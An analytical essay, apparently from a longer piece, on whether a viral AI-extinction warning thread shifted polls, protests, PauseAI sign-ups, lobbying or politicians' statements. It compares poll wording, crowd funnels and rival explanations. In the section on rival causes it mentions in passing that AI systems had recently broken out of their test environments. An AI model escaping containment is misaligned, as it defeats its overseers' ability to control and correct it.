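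A poll taken after the thread can show what the thread changed only if an earlier poll asked the same question. The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from another question in the Quinnipiac poll, which asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as "little changed" from March.

That result rules out a huge shift in the general mood, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, which is typical, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points. The question is also about daily life, so the answers could stay the same even if people became much more afraid of extinction.

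Polls that ask different questions about extinction can't safely be compared to measure a change in opinion. A poll in May and June found that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while 37% in the September poll chose "significant" or "almost certain". That ten-point difference could appear even if nobody had changed their mind, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call it a significant risk and still say that extinction is unlikely.

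Question wording and order matter for the older figures too. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. All respondents had just answered a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have made some of them more worried.

Several pollsters have repeated their own questions over a longer period. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Gallup (2026) asks whether it does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked whether the government does enough to regulate AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about extinction with its 2023 level.

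| What people said | Earlier | Latest | Do the dates isolate the thread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 | No, all before it |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 | No, all before it |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 | No, all before it |
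| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 | No, three years apart |
| Conservatives concerned about the same (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 | No, three years apart |

Much of the hostility to AI therefore predates the thread. In Pew's series, nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and the total has barely changed since. The rise Gallup found in 2026 was sharpest among people aged 18 to 29, 47% of whom now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. YouGov found that concern about extinction specifically also increased between March and June 2025, well before Coxon resigned.

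Liberals have only recently become more worried about extinction than conservatives. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried, but since then concern has risen 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If the warnings had persuaded both groups equally, concern would have risen in both. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some conservatives, and liberals may have come to distrust an industry they associate with him. Still, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk.

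YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* ten days after the thread. The headline is consistent with the warnings having had an effect, but British concern could have been rising before September, as it was in the United States.

### How many people want a pause

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to carry on. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

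Nearly half of Americans wanted a pause in one September poll and fewer than a third did in another, so campaigners and their opponents can each cite an accurate figure. The results probably differ because many people who choose a pause over carrying on would prefer a slowdown if offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. PauseAI is therefore asking for more than most of the public wants, though the public is closer to its position than to that of companies that want to go faster.

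Regulation is much more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Regulation already had plenty of support before the thread. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. With support already that high, even a very persuasive campaign can't raise it much.

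The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026 and a similar number in June and July, using the same core questions about AI both times. These surveys provide a good baseline for measuring what changed in September. A third round would show whether opinion moved faster after the thread than before it.

### Believing without caring much

Most voters who expect AI to cause human extinction don't treat it as an important political issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI would probably cause extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was probable but didn't put AI in their top two.

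That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. About 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these numbers rough, but people who thought AI would probably kill everyone were apparently hardly more likely than other voters to make it a political priority.

Some respondents may have answered the extinction question without much thought. Others may believe the risk is real but feel that voting can't prevent it, or expect extinction to happen long after they are dead. Asking people for only their top two concerns also leaves out lower-ranked ones, and someone struggling to pay for rent and medicine already has two. The Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI fits this pattern.

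Concern doesn't stop people from using AI either. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week. This may be consistent, since the pause that most groups want would leave today's chatbots running. But it suggests that worry alone would not be enough to get many people to join a boycott.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by talking about everyday harms. In surveys from five countries, they identified two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as especially receptive to messages about such harms and more likely to take civic action. The researchers expect concern about jobs or mental health to make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. This is plausible, but people who say in a survey that they would act often don't, and a law that protects jobs might not reduce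 the risks from superintelligence.

If Coxon's thread changed public opinion, it may have done so by making people care more about a risk they already half believed in. That would hardly show up in a question about whether AI is dangerous. Repeating The Argument's top-two question would be a better test. A rise from 6% to 12% in the share of voters ranking AI in their top two issues would matter more to a politician than a few extra points of concern, because those voters might choose a candidate on that basis.

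### From 169 million views to 1,000 marchers

In the roughly ten weeks after the thread, known crowd sizes ranged from about two dozen outside Dreamforce to about 1,000 in London. If all the protests in that period, including the October walkout, drew a total of 5,000 people, which is probably an overestimate, there was one protester for every 34,000 views.

The ratio looks so bad for the movement partly because it compares views with marchers. Some people saw the post several times, and most X users live nowhere near London or San Francisco. The table uses invented shares to show how ordinary losses could turn 169 million views into a London march of 1,000.

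| Step | Share who remain | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the opening post | | 169 million |
| Different people, at four views each | 1 in 4 | 42 million |
| Live close enough to attend | 2% | 845,000 |
| Take the warning seriously | 20% | 169,000 |
| Hear about the march in time | 10% | 16,900 |
| Go | 6% | About 1,000 |

Organisers have little control over where X's users live, but they can influence how many sympathisers hear of a march. In this example, reaching 20% of them instead of 10% would double the crowd without persuading anyone new.

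Coxon urged other researchers to speak up, but he didn't ask the public to march, and the thread gave no date or place for a protest. Most of his readers had no obvious next step, while Siliconversations' video about emailing politicians gave viewers something they could do from home.

The timing of the protests made things worse. The thread got most of its views in two days, but a reader who was frightened on 9 September and free that weekend had little to join. The following week's protests were on a Tuesday and a Thursday. The national walkout in the United States came six weeks after the thread, also on a Tuesday, and the big London march came more than ten weeks after it.

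People usually go to a protest with someone they know, or because someone they know expects them to come. A stranger who sees a post about it on X has a much weaker tie, and nobody notices if they stay at home. This is one reason unions and churches can fill a square even when they have fewer followers than a popular YouTuber.

Small crowds are therefore weak evidence that the public rejected the warning, but they do show that the movement can't count views as supporters. A campaign that told a minister it had 169 million supporters would overstate the number by a factor of many thousands, if supporters are people willing to turn up to a protest.

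### Members and money

Sign-ups are the best evidence that the thread led to more than views. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign within days. Even if only 20,000 joined and everyone who marched in November was among them, at most one in 20 of those who joined marched. That is a large drop, but the drop from views to sign-ups was far larger.

Signing up may involve no more than leaving an email address. PauseAI's British chapter has described a future with 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers who contact their politicians whenever AI comes up. The September surge took the campaign past 10,000 sign-ups, but to tell how many of the new people are that committed, the chapter would need to know how many had opened its emails, come to a meeting or written to an MP by December. If it published that count, outsiders could judge the surge much better than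 they can from the sign-ups.

Other groups' figures measure different kinds of commitment. PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members, and paying for membership shows more commitment than joining a mailing list. QuitGPT claims 2.5 million participants, the largest number in the movement, but that count includes people who only shared the news.

Donations were slow before the thread. By June 2026 the British chapter had raised about £5,000 from individuals towards a budget of £100,000 a year. The global organisation needed $300,000 a year to survive, so the donation that Maxime Fournes said would last two months was probably about $50,000. Neither figure includes donations made after 8 September. A lasting rise in small monthly donations would be good evidence that the new supporters had stayed, but one large donation might reflect only a single donor's interest.

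### What politicians did

Politicians responded to the thread much faster than crowds did. Within about 48 hours, Lichtenberg reports, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. A week later, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said, "We need to pump the brakes," and asked for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

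The US defence department dismissed the warning, as the headline of The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* indicates. Trump also dismissed it. David Sacks, the critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", responded to Coxon's claims by writing that Anthropic must pause its share offering until someone could investigate them. His demand would have hurt one company without slowing AI development in general, and it shows that politicians can use a warning for purposes its author never intended.

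The speed of a statement is good evidence of what prompted it. Cruz probably wouldn't have chosen those words on that day if the thread hadn't been in the news. But a senator risks almost nothing by making a statement. It would mean much more if Cruz sponsored a bill, or voted for one that the AI industry opposed.

Bernie Sanders went further when he and Greg Casar announced the bill to ban superintelligence, but he had taken up the subject long before September. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in the spring that he had appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, the researcher who advised creators to speak plainly. Lichtenberg also describes Sanders as having "been working to introduce legislation". The thread can't have given him the idea, though it may have affected when he announced the bill and how many people heard about it.

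If anyone in the safety movement influenced Sanders, it may have been a few researchers, including Ladish, who were willing to talk to him months before most Americans had heard of Coxon.

### Lobbying

A group of volunteers too small to stand out as a street protest can still reach many politicians by lobbying. PauseAI US planned a conference in Washington for April 2026 where supporters would learn to lobby and then meet with the offices of their representative and both their senators. De Simone describes dozens of supporters from 18 states lobbying Congress. If they met with the offices of both senators from each of those states, they reached 36 of the 100 Senate offices.

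ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff. That figure measures how much work the group did, rather than what any politician did afterwards, and a meeting may not change anything.

In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI's British chapter criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The chapter believes its letter was at least part of the reason.

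This is probably the best evidence so far of the movement's influence. The letter concerned a specific failing, and the company soon did what its critics wanted. But Time magazine had also reported the failing, the institute presumably wanted access, and DeepMind may already have planned to give it. The organisers' claim to "at least part" of the credit is reasonable, but nobody outside the company can check it. Even if it is correct, early testing is much less than a pause in development.

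In December 2025 the chapter also helped bring about a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. That influence is easier to establish, since one could compare the drafts with what MPs said, but it's more limited because a debate of this kind doesn't change the law.

### Who or what made the difference

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, compares the situation before the thread to a powder keg that Coxon stumbled into. If that is right, another event might have set it off a few weeks later, and politicians would now be crediting someone else. Three other causes were present in September: AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments, many Americans were angry about data centres, and the midterm elections were two months away.

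Data centres had already changed some politicians' behaviour before Coxon posted. Over the summer Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties who had welcomed the industry, both moved to pause or restrict new projects. Concern about electricity bills explains their decisions far better than concern about superintelligence. Polls cited by Lichtenberg put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or higher, above opposition to nuclear plants.

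| Response | What else could explain it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz's remark | The summer's AI incidents | What Cruz said about them in July and August |
| Sanders's bill | Sanders was already working on the issue | Dated drafts from before 8 September |
| British calls for a treaty or a ban | Earlier lobbying by ControlAI and PauseAI | Whether the same politicians had signed earlier statements |
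| State limits on data centres | Electricity prices and local opposition | Records of who contacted the governors |
| DeepMind's early access for testers | The company's own plans, or press coverage | Emails between DeepMind and the institute |

The British responses may have depended on both lobbying and the thread. ControlAI and PauseAI had spent years persuading politicians to sign statements and letters about AI risk, so more of them had a demand ready. The thread gave them an occasion to speak and made more reporters want to hear it. Organisers can fairly claim some credit in a case like this, but dividing it into percentages would be meaningless.

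The election's effect is harder to separate from the other influences, because it gave every American politician a reason to echo voters' views. Van Hollen spoke on the day Politico published its poll, so he may have been responding to the 63% as much as to Coxon. Politicians who still work on a bill in 2027, with no election for more than a year, are more likely to be sincere.

Coxon's thread would have spread much the same way if nobody had ever marched, so even if it changed what politicians said, that wouldn't show that protests work. To show that protest made a difference, researchers would have to compare politicians who had been exposed to protests with similar ones who hadn't.

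Lobbying groups could run such a test themselves. Volunteers tend to live where people already agree with them, so simply comparing the offices they visit with the rest would exaggerate their influence. But a group with time for only half the offices on its list could pick that half at random and compare the results:

effect of visits = change among visited offices − change among unvisited offices

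Suppose 5% of the offices in each group supported a bill beforehand, and 20% of the visited offices and 12% of the others did afterwards. Support rose 15 points among the visited offices and 7 among the others, so the visits added about 8 points. The 7 points would reflect everything that affected both groups, including Coxon, data centres and the election.

Organisers can't easily assign marches at random, but rain sometimes has a similar effect, because it keeps people away from a protest without otherwise changing what their representative thinks about AI. In principle, researchers could use a walkout across 50 sites, like the one in October, to compare rainy sites with dry ones. With about two dozen people at each site, though, the difference would almost certainly be too small to detect.
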